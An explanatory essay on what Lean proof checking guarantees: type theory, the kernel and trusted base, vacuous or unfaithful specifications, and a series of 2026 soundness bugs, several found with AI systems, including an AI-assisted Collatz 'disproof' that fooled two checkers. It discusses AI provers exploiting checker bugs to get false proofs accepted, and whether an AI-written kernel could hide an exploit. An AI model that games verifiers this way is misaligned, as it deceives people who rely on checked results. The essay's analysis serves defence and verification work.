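# What a machine-checked proof guarantees: type systems, specifications and the gap between a formal model and its domain

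## What a proof assistant checks, and the inference drawn from it

A proof assistant is a program for writing statements and proofs in a formal language and checking that each proof establishes its statement. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are among the best known. Mathematicians use them to check theorems, and engineers use them to check software. The engineers write a specification, a formal statement of what a program must do, and then prove that the program meets it on every input, including inputs nobody thought to test. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the core of an operating system, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack as examples.

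For decades, writing formal proofs was slow work for specialists. AI systems now write them too, and some of these proofs are far too long for anyone to read. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People who want to know whether the conclusion of such a proof is true have only the report that a checker accepted it. How much they can infer from that depends on what the checker compares.

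### Propositions as types

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. Like Rocq, it is based on type theory. A type classifies terms, and the checker enforces the classification. For example, `3` is a term of type `Nat`, the natural numbers, and a function that expects a `Nat` will not accept a piece of text. The notation `t : A` means that `t` is a term of type `A`. Ordinary programming languages have types of this kind, but Lean and Rocq, unlike most of them, also treat propositions as types. The proofs of a proposition `p` are the terms of that type, so proving `p` means writing down a term `t` with `t : p`. The lecture *A general introduction to type theory* credits the idea to Church, Curry, Howard and de Bruijn.

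Implication is the easiest case. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. An early example in the *Propositions and Proofs* chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4 is `p → q → p`, "if p, then if q, then p". Its proof is a function that takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns the proof of p. Checking that this function has the right type is the same operation as checking that the proof is valid.

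"For every" works similarly, except that the type of the result may depend on the argument. A proof that every natural number n has some property B is a function that takes n and returns a proof of B(n). Since B(5) and B(6) are different propositions, the function returns terms of different types for 5 and 6. Type theorists call such types dependent. A proof of a "there exists" statement consists of a witness, which is a specific value, and a proof that this value has the required property. For example, to prove that 3 is odd, where odd means equal to 2k + 1 for some k, one supplies k = 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

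Negation is defined using `False`, a proposition that has no proofs. "Not p" is the function type `p → False`, so refuting p means showing how to turn a proof of p into a proof of `False`. Lean's rule `False.elim` turns a proof of `False` into a proof of any proposition, which logicians call the principle of explosion. The rule is harmless as long as nobody can prove `False`, but an axiom that made `False` provable would make every proposition provable. For the same reason, a theorem with contradictory hypotheses has no content, since any conclusion follows from them.

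### The kernel and the code around it

Few users write proof terms by hand. Most write tactics, commands such as `simp` (for "simplify") that run a search and build the term. The elaborator translates what the user typed, including notation, abbreviations and tactic scripts, into Lean's much simpler core language. The finished term then goes to the kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects proofs. The kernel infers the term's type and tests whether that type is equal, under the rules of the logic, to the statement the user claimed to have proved. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, describes this as the step that determines whether a proof is correct.

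The kernel does not search for proofs. If a tactic has a bug and builds a bad term, the kernel rejects the term, so bugs in tactics waste users' time but do not make Lean accept false theorems. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. Under this criterion, people who want to believe a result need to trust only a small checker that runs at the end, however complicated the search for the proof was.

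*Lean*, a lecture from a cryptography course at MIT (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), puts the C++ kernel at about 8,000 lines. That is short enough that others have reimplemented it from scratch in Rust and in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that its Lean version runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original and can check all of Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that most Lean proofs draw on.

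This lets an untrusted AI system write the proof. Freer and Subramanian compare a proof term to a cryptographic certificate, which one party produces by any means it likes and another can check with little computation. A language model can guess, hallucinate and fail a thousand times without casting doubt on the attempt that passes. In Lean, however, the code that builds a proof can perform arbitrary actions on the computer, including tampering with the system that is about to check it. For this reason, *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends building the proof in a sandbox and checking the exported term outside it.

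The elaborator is harder to exclude from the trusted code than the tactics are. Users and developers argued about this for some weeks in a thread on Lean's public forum, *Is elaboration part of trusted code?* (Nowak, Bailey and Böving, 2025). Henrik Böving argued that it doesn't matter how the elaborator translates a proof, since any term that passes the kernel will do. But the elaborator also translates the definitions and the statement of the theorem. If it got those wrong, the kernel would be checking a different statement from the one on the screen. Jakub Nowak imagined an elaborator that turned every statement into `True`, and pointed out that all of Mathlib would still compile. Another participant replied that users would soon notice, because they would also be able to prove 0 = 1.

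Böving considers an unnoticed error of this kind extremely unlikely, because the mistranslated statement would have to pass the type checker and also be provable by the proof the user had in mind. This argument is persuasive when the user spends days on a theorem and sees the state of the proof at every step. It is weaker when an AI system does the proving and no person watches the steps, because it depends partly on a person noticing the error.

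### Axioms and the trusted base

An axiom in Lean is a constant that the user postulates by giving it a name and a type, without constructing it. If the type is a proposition, postulating a term of that type declares the proposition true, and Lean cannot check whether it is. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* gives a two-line example that postulates a proof of `False` and then uses it to prove that 2 = 5.

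Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. Propositional extensionality makes logically equivalent propositions equal. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians build new objects by declaring old ones equal, as when pairs of natural numbers with the same difference become a single integer. Choice produces an element of any type that has one, without specifying which, and it gives Lean classical logic, in which every proposition is either true or false. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list also shows whether a proof is unfinished, because any theorem that depends on a gap filled with the placeholder `sorry` has `sorryAx` in its list.

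The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a proof's acceptance to show that the theorem holds. For a proof in Lean, it includes the logic and its axioms, the kernel program, and the hardware and operating system underneath. Kernels have had bugs, which is one reason to have several. Some proofs also use compiled code for calculations that would take the kernel too long. The compiler then becomes part of the trusted base, and Lean records this as an extra axiom.

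When a proof is about a program, the kernel checks a statement about the program as Lean's logic represents it. Anyone who runs the compiled version also relies on the compiler that turned Lean into C and the one that turned the C into machine code.

### A theorem with no content

Take the informal claim "every prime above 2 is odd". An informal claim is what a person means or announces, in ordinary or mathematical language. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* sets a good formal version of this one beside a bad one. Here are both, in matching form and with proofs:

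```lean
theorem odd_of_prime_above_two :
    ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p :=
  fun p hp h => hp.odd_of_ne_two (by omega)

theorem primes_are_odd :
    ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → p = 4 → Odd p := by
  intro p hp h
  subst h
  norm_num at hp
```

The second line of each theorem is its formal statement, and the proof follows `:=`. The statement of `odd_of_prime_above_two` is that for every natural number p, if p is prime and greater than 2, then p is odd. Its proof is a function that takes a number, a proof that the number is prime and a proof that it exceeds 2, and returns a proof that it is odd. One can apply it to 3, 5 or any other odd prime.

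In `primes_are_odd`, the hypothesis `2 < p` has been replaced by `p = 4`. Lean accepts this theorem as well. The proof substitutes 4 for p, which turns the hypothesis `hp` into "4 is prime". The tactic `norm_num` shows that this is false, and "p is odd" then follows by the principle of explosion, which says that a false hypothesis implies anything. "p is even" or "0 = 1" would follow in the same way. The function has the right type, but nobody can ever apply it, because no number is both prime and equal to 4.

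A theorem is vacuous if it is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold. `primes_are_odd` is vacuous. The theorem is true and the kernel was right to accept its proof, but it gives no information about any prime. The name the author picked suggests otherwise, but the kernel does not check whether a theorem's name matches its statement.

A vacuous theorem is the extreme case of a formal statement that covers less than the informal claim. A theorem that kept the hypothesis `2 < p` and added `p < 100` would not be vacuous, but it would still cover much less than the informal claim.

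### Four meanings of "correct"

When people call a machine-checked result correct, they may mean that the derivation is valid, meaning that each step follows from the axioms and hypotheses by the rules of the logic. This is the property the kernel tests.

They may mean that the logic is consistent. For Lean, according to *Elaboration and Compilation* in The Lean Language Reference, this amounts to there being no proof of `False` without added axioms. The proof that 2 = 5 from a postulated `False` is valid but worthless because its assumptions contradict each other, and in an inconsistent logic every proof would be worthless in the same way. Checking another proof cannot show that the logic is consistent, so the evidence has to come from an argument about the logic as a whole. Carneiro gives such an argument for Lean, assuming that standard set theory with added axioms for very large infinite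 sets is consistent.

A third possibility is that the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it expresses the informal claim. `primes_are_odd` has a valid derivation in a logic that is consistent as far as anyone knows, but it is not faithful to "every prime above 2 is odd".

Finally, they may mean that the formal description is true of its domain, the subject that the claim is about. This question hardly comes up with prime numbers, but it does with software. Freer and Subramanian define a small function, `authorize`, that takes a list of "allow" or "deny" decisions and returns a single decision. They prove that one "deny" anywhere in the list makes the result "deny", whatever the other decisions are. This faithfully expresses the rule that one denial overrides every permission. But if a company's server leaves some of its policies out of the list, or ignores the result, the wrong person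 can get into an account even though the theorem is still true.

### The inference

Someone who hears that a proof was checked and concludes that the claim is true is relying on all four kinds of correctness, usually without separating them. Written out, the inference has five premises:

1. The checker accepts only valid derivations in a consistent logic.
2. The types and definitions in the theorem mean what readers take them to mean.
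3. The theorem that the checker accepted is the theorem that was announced.
4. The formal statement has the same meaning as the informal claim.
5. The theorem's assumptions hold in the domain.

Therefore, the claim is true.

Definitions, announcements and meanings are easy to confuse. Suppose somebody announces a Lean proof that every prime above 2 is odd. If an earlier file has redefined `Odd` so that it holds for every number, readers will misunderstand a theorem that looks normal, and premise 2 fails. If the announcement displays the statement with `2 < p` but the checker accepted a version with `p = 4` in its place, premise 3 fails. Software can catch that mismatch by comparing the two formal statements. If the announcement displays the `p = 4` version but describes it as "every prime above 2 is odd", premise 4 fails. The comparison can't catch this mistake because it is in the step from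 Lean to English.

Premise 5 covers axioms as well as hypotheses, and it requires more than consistency. The assumption "Every account has exactly one owner" is consistent, but it is false for a bank with joint accounts.

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. Even its strictest checking procedure, which uses a sandbox and an independent checker, requires the user to assume that the trusted copy of the statement contains no human error. De Moura divides the work the same way in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, where AI systems generate the proofs and people have to read the definitions and understand the statements.

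The inference depends on all five premises. A reader who is 95 per cent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 77 per cent sure that all five hold. Knowing that the kernel is flawless and the logic consistent would raise that to about 81 per cent.

If a premise fails, the inference no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. For example, every prime above 2 is odd, even though `primes_are_odd` gives no support to that claim. Finding a flaw in a formal statement removes a reason to believe the claim. Showing that the claim is false would require a counterexample, such as an even prime above 2 or a request that the server allowed despite a denial.

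## Whether acceptance by the checker means the proof is valid

Lean's home page has carried the strongest form of premise 1, the claim that the system's minimal trusted kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" in mathematical proof and in software and hardware verification. In July and August 2026, several people, most of them working with AI systems, found ways to make the official kernel accept a proof of `False`.

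None of these proofs revealed a contradiction in Lean's logic, and the developers have fixed the faults behind them. But premise 1 can fail in several ways, each needing a different remedy. A theorem may depend on an unfinished step or on an axiom that somebody added. The logic may be inconsistent. The kernel may contain a programming mistake and accept terms that the logic forbids. Or the kernel's source code may be correct, but there may be a mistake in the compiler or in the runtime, the code that manages memory and basic operations while a program runs.

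### Unfinished steps and added axioms

Unfinished steps and added axioms are the easiest of these problems to detect. When the kernel has accepted a proof, the editor displays a blue double check mark next to the theorem. According to The Lean Language Reference, the mark appears even if the theorem depends on an earlier one whose proof is only `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals both this dependence on an unfinished proof and any added axioms.

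The command helps only if somebody runs it. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of Lean's public forum, Yury Kudryashov explained that Mathlib relies on Lean's warnings to catch `sorry` and on human reviewers to reject added axioms. He thought this worked well as long as nobody was trying to fool the reviewers. He also suspected that the AI company DeepSeek had not run one of its proofs through ordinary Lean compilation, which would have exposed the problem.

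### The consistency of the logic

An inconsistent logic would be harder to notice, because the axiom list would look normal and a second checker for the same logic would accept the same bad proofs. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* recalls a precedent from the beginning of the 20th century, when mathematicians discovered an unintended contradiction in the set theory on which much of their subject rested.

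If Lean's logic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. This follows from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which applies to every consistent formal theory that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program could list. A consistency proof in Lean would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency too.

Logicians therefore settle for relative consistency, showing that if one theory is consistent, so is another. Carneiro does this for Lean by interpreting types as sets and terms as their elements. `False` becomes the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to be an element of a set that has none. Conversely, if Lean's logic is consistent, so is the extended set theory that Carneiro assumes, which means that no weaker consistency assumption would give the same result. Mathematicians have studied the extra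 axioms for decades without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence that they are consistent but not a proof.

The argument also has to describe the logic that the kernel implements. In December 2021, Carneiro wrote in a Zulip thread that his account was a bit out of date because Lean 4 had made relevant changes to the kernel (Zulip Chat Archive, 2021). The biggest, he said, was that the kernel now handled nested inductive types itself. The bug behind the best-known false proof of 2026 was in that part of the kernel.

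### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to settle it for nearly a century. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

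On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it to Lean's developers as issue 14576. His reduction showed that the "disproof" gave no information about Collatz sequences, because the same method would have proved any proposition.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the fault to a missing check on nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. For instance, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The definition is nested when the new type occurs inside another type, as in the Zulip Chat Archive's example of a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. To process this definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary one that replaces "list of trees" with its own copy of the list type.

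Some types take parameters that do not appear in any of their components. When the kernel generated the auxiliary definition for such a type, it dropped the unused parameters and never checked them. It could therefore miss an argument that broke the typing rules, and someone could use such an argument to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`.

Ordinary Lean code would not trigger this bug, because the elaborator checks those arguments before the kernel receives them. But a metaprogram, which runs while Lean builds the proof, can exploit the bug by passing a definition directly to the kernel. Some participants in the discussion wanted to restrict metaprogramming. De Moura called this misguided, since an attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's stored proof files by hand. The bug violated the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the kernel to reject bad terms on its own.

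Nanoda did check the arguments that the official kernel skipped. It accepted the "disproof" because of an unrelated mistake in how it handled projections, terms that extract one component of a structured value, such as the first entry of a pair. A projection includes the name of the type that it takes apart, and nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this mistake, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so nanoda's current version no longer had it. In Kumar's file, the official kernel never inspected the expression that the older nanoda wrongly accepted.

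According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, proposed another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report and put out a new release the same day. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, the bug worked even against comparator, the tool for the manual's sandboxed checking procedure. The sandbox didn't help because the exported term still went to a kernel that lacked the check.

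De Moura describes the fault as an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. This seems right, since the rules of the logic require every argument to have the correct type. But the faulty code performed a construction that Carneiro's account of the logic did not cover, so the programmers had less to check it against. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic post about the case, notes that people have also found soundness bugs (bugs that let a checker accept false theorems) in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

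### The bug hunt of August 2026

Other discoveries came before and after the Collatz case that summer. Three days before Kumar published his file, the developers had fixed a different soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) treats it as less serious. An attacker could exploit it only by running code in the same process as the kernel, and anyone who can do that has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

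Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes from those weeks. Five of them fixed soundness bugs, including Hulin's and issue 14576, and a sixth fixed a possible soundness bug. Two of the five bugs also affected people who used comparator without an external checker.

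The developers published a second postmortem on 24 August, on the bug hunt that followed the Collatz case. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Selsam reported all three using OpenAI's internal models.

One of the kernel faults involved the test for whether two terms are equal. This test never confirms a false equality, but it misses some true ones. For example, it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and combined them, so after the first two comparisons it would also report that a equals c. The extra equality was true, but the result of a comparison now depended on which comparisons had come before. A deliberately constructed input used this to produce a definition whose parts did not fit together,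 and derived `False` from it. The developers replaced the store with one that records each pair separately.

The other kernel fault let a function extract data from a proof. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a proof of "there is an odd number" that uses the witness 1 equals one that uses the witness 3. If a function could extract the witness as a number, it would return 1 and 3 for equal inputs, which would make 1 equal to 3. The kernel has a guard against such extraction, but when it could not determine whether a term was a proposition, it treated the term as not a proposition and skipped the guard instead of rejecting the term. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

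According to the release notes, all three routes require a specially constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people who check only their own work. The damage was also limited because a formal proof is a file that anyone can recheck after a kernel is fixed. Valid proofs still pass, and the "disproof" of Collatz fails.

### Faults in the runtime

The remaining route from August used a bug in Lean's runtime, not in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when its count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make it overflow, so that the runtime freed memory the kernel was still using. Selsam's report extended this into a proof of `False`. Kernels that do not run on Lean's runtime were unaffected.

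In September, the security firm Trail of Bits announced a different kind of runtime fault. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a “proof” of the theorem that fits in a screenshot, while Anthropic's genuine Lean proof takes 13 million lines. Ilunga's team came across the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method.

Many of Lean's basic functions have two versions, a logical definition that the kernel uses to check proofs and faster compiled code that the computer runs. The two are supposed to agree. Trail of Bits found a disagreement in a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the logical definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole original text. In a proof by native evaluation, Lean accepts the compiled code's result as an axiom. Ilunga's proof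 used ordinary evaluation to show that the piece was empty and native evaluation to show that it was not. Both Fermat's theorem and its negation follow from this contradiction.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. The kernel had correctly derived a consequence of a false axiom. The editor showed the usual blue check marks, but `#print axioms` listed a fourth axiom for the native evaluation, so running the command would have warned a reader. The memory fault that Selsam reported is more troubling in this respect, because it corrupted the kernel while the kernel was running and did not need an extra axiom.

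Projects that allow some native evaluation need to filter axioms carefully. Since version 4.29, Lean has created a separate axiom for each use of native evaluation, with a name based on the theorem's. The documentation for Axiom Math's checking service, *verify proof*, explains how to permit all axioms whose names fit this pattern, but advises against doing so for untrusted code because an attacker could give a malicious axiom a matching name. External checkers don't help with native evaluation because they have no access to Lean's compiler. *who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes another runtime fault, found through lean-zip, a verified compression program.

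### Whether several checkers make error unlikely

The usual answer to worries about the kernel is to run more than one, because a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Hindustan Times makes this argument in its article on the Riemann proof, in which Lean's developers declared "full confidence" after running the proof through the checker. If two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both would accept only one in a million. Lean (2026) adds in a presentation that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

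In the Collatz case, the official kernel and nanoda had different bugs, so the premise of this argument was true, but its conclusion was still false because a single proof exploited both bugs. The one-in-a-million figure is based on the assumption that faulty proofs occur independently of the checkers' weaknesses. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an attacker, or an AI system that searches for anything the checkers will accept, can keep looking until it finds one proof that gets past both.

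Bug 14576 made the search easier because the official kernel ignored the unchecked argument entirely, so one could put anything there that would mislead the other checker. A bug of this kind can be combined with almost any weakness elsewhere.

Some checkers are also partly derived from others, so they can share bugs. Lean4Lean had bug 14576 too, because Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. Another derived checker, sonanoda, began as a modified copy of nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*. The arena, a site that runs many kernels on the same tests, found that sonanoda correctly rejected all 49 of its bad proofs, but those tests cover only the kinds of bad proof that people have already thought of. Adding sonanoda to nanoda would give much less protection than adding a kernel written from scratch.

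The record of independent checking is still fairly good. Nanoda caught all the kernel mistakes that Selsam found in the first round and both of the attacks that an OpenAI agent built on the equality test. When nanoda failed in August, on the boundary between proofs and data, the developers believe that Lean4Lean would have been right. In July, Lean4Lean shared the official kernel's fault, but the current nanoda did not. A user who required up-to-date versions of all three checkers to agree would probably have rejected all these false proofs. Using up-to-date versions matters because Kumar's file passed a nanoda that was only a week old. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default, and the developers follow its changes daily.

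A second checker is useful, but how much it adds depends on where the proof came from. If a mathematician wrote the proof, acceptance by one kernel is already strong evidence that it is valid, and acceptance by a second makes an unnoticed error very unlikely. But if the proof came from a capable system that was rewarded for getting proofs accepted, we cannot simply multiply the two checkers' error rates to estimate the chance that both wrongly accepted it.

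### Verified kernels

A proof that a kernel's algorithm never accepts a contradiction would be better than a comparison between kernels that might all be wrong. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean partly for this reason, since Lean can be used to state and prove properties of the program. In August 2026 the consistency proof for Lean4Lean did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thinks anyone completing that part would have discovered bug 14576, because the proof would have failed.

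*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude (Fable and Opus) wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Breitner at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems that a development has built up. A model assigns a set to each of its types and an element of that set to each term of the type, as in Carneiro's argument. Since the set for `False` is empty, no environment that con-leche accepts can contain a proof of `False`. If somebody postulates a proof of `False` as an axiom, the resulting environment has no model, so con-leche cannot accept it if the theorem is right.

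The proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent, and Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. According to the announcement of Lean4Lean in the Zulip Chat Archive, proving that a kernel's computations always finish would require extremely large infinite numbers, so a verification has to allow for computations that might run forever. This does not threaten soundness, since a check that never finishes never accepts anything.

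The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, which creates a circularity unrelated to Gödel. If the official kernel has an undiscovered bug and the proof happens to depend on it, con-leche could be unsound despite the proof. Checking the proof with con-leche itself would not rule this out, because an unsound kernel might accept a false proof of its own soundness. Other kernels can check the proof too, and each one that accepts it makes this scenario less likely but does not rule it out.

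The proof seems very unlikely to exploit a checker bug by accident, because the known bugs needed carefully constructed inputs. A deliberate exploit is harder to rule out on general grounds, because an AI system wrote the proof and AI systems found most of that summer's bugs. But it would have had to escape Breitner's supervision, and others can compare the code with the developers' published explanation of how the proof works.

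The proof covers con-leche's algorithm, but users run a compiled program, and Lean's compiler or runtime could introduce errors. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust kernel called con-ron, and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A compiler bug that affected con-leche would be very unlikely to affect con-ron in the same way, because Rust has its own compiler and runtime. This argument again relies on independence, and also on Aeneas representing Rust programs correctly. But to get an invalid proof past both kernels, an attacker would now have to find matching faults in the two compilers or runtimes, because the checking algorithm has no mistakes to exploit.

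In Lean 4.35.0, the command `lake check` exports a development and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs the checkers nanoda, Lean4Lean, con-leche and con-ron, and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

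Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, and AI-written developments have become much larger. De Moura mentions one of more than 50 million lines and reports proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to developments of this size, and that checking them will require more compact export files and a way to recheck only the parts that changed.

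## What the choice of type system lets a statement say

Even with a perfect kernel, people can misread a theorem if they misunderstand its types and definitions. Premise 2 of the inference is that they understand them correctly. The type system affects how likely this is, because type systems differ in how much of a requirement they put into the type and in how they treat expressions such as 1/0.

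### Sorting under three types

Suppose a program has to sort a list of natural numbers into increasing order. Here are three types that a Lean programmer could give it:

```lean
abbrev ListToList := List Nat → List Nat

abbrev ListToSorted :=
  List Nat → {r : List Nat // r.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)}

abbrev Sorting :=
  (l : List Nat) → {r : List Nat // r.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ r.Perm l}
```

`{r : List Nat // ...}` is the type of lists r that have the property after the double slash. A program that returns a term of this type must supply a list and a proof that the list has the property. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that no entry is greater than a later one, and `r.Perm l` means that r is a rearrangement of l.

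`ListToList` excludes a program that returns a piece of text, but it admits one that returns its input unchanged. `ListToSorted` excludes that program and admits this one:

```lean
def emptySort : ListToSorted := fun _ => ⟨[], List.Pairwise.nil⟩
```

`emptySort` ignores its input and returns the empty list, which is sorted. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input would rule this out, but a program could still turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. Requiring the same length as well would still allow [1, 1, 3].

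`Sorting` excludes all of these because a rearrangement contains each number as many times as the original list does. Only one rearrangement of a list of natural numbers is in increasing order, so every program of this type returns the right list for every input. The program may still be too slow to use. One that tries every rearrangement until it finds a sorted one also has this type, and for 30 numbers it could run for longer than the age of the universe. If the list instead contains bank transactions to be sorted by date, the corresponding type allows two transactions from the same day to come out in either order, which matters if the bank charges a fee whenever the balance drops below zero during the day.

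### Simple, refinement and dependent types

In a system with simple types, such as Isabelle/HOL, the type of a sorting function is only "list of numbers to list of numbers". Type checking at this level is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can settle every case. Lamport and Paulson add in *Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?* (1999) that the standard algorithm also infers most types, so users rarely have to write them. Isabelle users state the rest of the requirement, that the output is a sorted rearrangement of the input, as a separate theorem. This theorem is as strong as the type `Sorting`, but users can use the function without proving it.

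A refinement type adds a condition to an existing type, as `ListToSorted` does. The proof assistant PVS allows any condition that its logic can express and calls the resulting types predicate subtypes. No algorithm can decide all such conditions, so PVS turns those it cannot settle into proof obligations for the user. Other systems, such as Liquid Haskell, restrict the conditions to ones that a solver can handle, so that checking stays automatic.

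`Sorting` is a dependent type because the condition on the output refers to the particular input `l`. A program of this type must supply a proof, which may take a person or an AI system a long time to find.

Dependent types also make it harder to replace an expression with an equal one. For a variable n, Lean does not treat "lists of length n" and "lists of length 0 + n" as the same type, because it cannot reduce 0 + n to n by computation alone. The user has to cite the theorem that 0 + n = n, and this citation becomes part of the expression, where it can obstruct later steps.

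Lamport and Paulson argue that type theories like Rocq's are no more powerful than higher-order logic or set theory for writing specifications. If so, a richer type system changes where people state requirements and which ones the machine enforces at every use, but not which requirements they can state. A programmer who replaces a `Sorting` function with `emptySort` gets a type error. In Isabelle, the replacement has an acceptable type, and the mistake appears only when somebody tries to prove the separate theorem, or a later result that needs it.

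### A balance that cannot be negative

Strong types can also make a theorem less informative. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no withdrawal makes a balance negative, and somebody represents balances as natural numbers:

```lean
def withdraw (balance amount : Nat) : Nat :=
  balance - amount

theorem never_negative (balance amount : Nat) :
    0 ≤ withdraw balance amount :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The proof uses the fact that no natural number is less than zero. It would work for any function that returns a natural number, so it gives no information about `withdraw`.

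`withdraw` has a serious fault because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero. The Lean documentation page *Natural numbers* includes a one-word proof that 5 − 10 = 0. If a customer with 5 euros withdraws 8, the new balance is 0 and the bank has lost 3 euros.

With integers in place of natural numbers, the theorem is false, since 5 − 8 = −3. Whoever tries to prove it will discover that the program never checks whether the account holds enough money. Here is a version with the check:

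```lean
def withdrawChecked (balance amount : Int) : Int :=
  if amount ≤ balance then balance - amount else balance

theorem stays_nonnegative (balance amount : Int) (h : 0 ≤ balance) :
    0 ≤ withdrawChecked balance amount := by
  unfold withdrawChecked
  split <;> omega
```

This theorem is true and informative, but using integers makes a new mistake possible. A customer with 5 euros can "withdraw" −100 euros. The check passes because −100 is less than 5, and the new balance is 105 euros. Requiring the amount to be a natural number would have prevented this.

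The bank could also ask for a proof that no money disappears, meaning that the new balance plus the amount withdrawn equals the old balance. For the original `withdraw`, this is false with natural numbers, because 0 + 8 is not 5. With integers it is true for every withdrawal, including an overdraft, because −3 + 8 = 5. So the type determines which theorem exposes the missing check, but someone who tries to prove both will find it with either type.

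### What 1/0 means

Truncated subtraction is one answer to a general problem. Formulas can apply a function outside its usual domain, as in 1/0 or the limit of a sequence that has none. But higher-order logic and the type theory behind Rocq have only total functions, which return a value for every argument of the right type, as *QED at Large* (2020) explains in a survey of verified software. Lean's type theory is the same in this respect. Designers can choose a value for 1/0, leave it unspecified, prevent people from writing it, or adopt a different logic. Their choice affects whether x/x = 1 holds for every number x:

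| Treatment | 1/0 | "x/x = 1 for every x" |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen value (Lean's Mathlib, Isabelle/HOL) | 0 | False, because 0/0 = 0 |
| Unspecified value (Lamport and Paulson's set theory) | Some unknown object | Unsettled when x = 0 |
| Proof argument or subtype (Agda, PVS) | Not a legal term | Not a legal statement unless x ≠ 0 |
| Partial terms (IMPS) | Undefined | False, because 0/0 has no value |

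Lean users call the arbitrary value in a definition like 1/0 = 0 a junk value. Setting x/0 to 0 makes many laws unconditional. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, gives the example (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z, which also holds when z = 0 because both sides are then 0. He notes that x/x = 1 still needs the condition x ≠ 0. Defining division this way cannot introduce a contradiction, because it just creates a new function, defined by cases.

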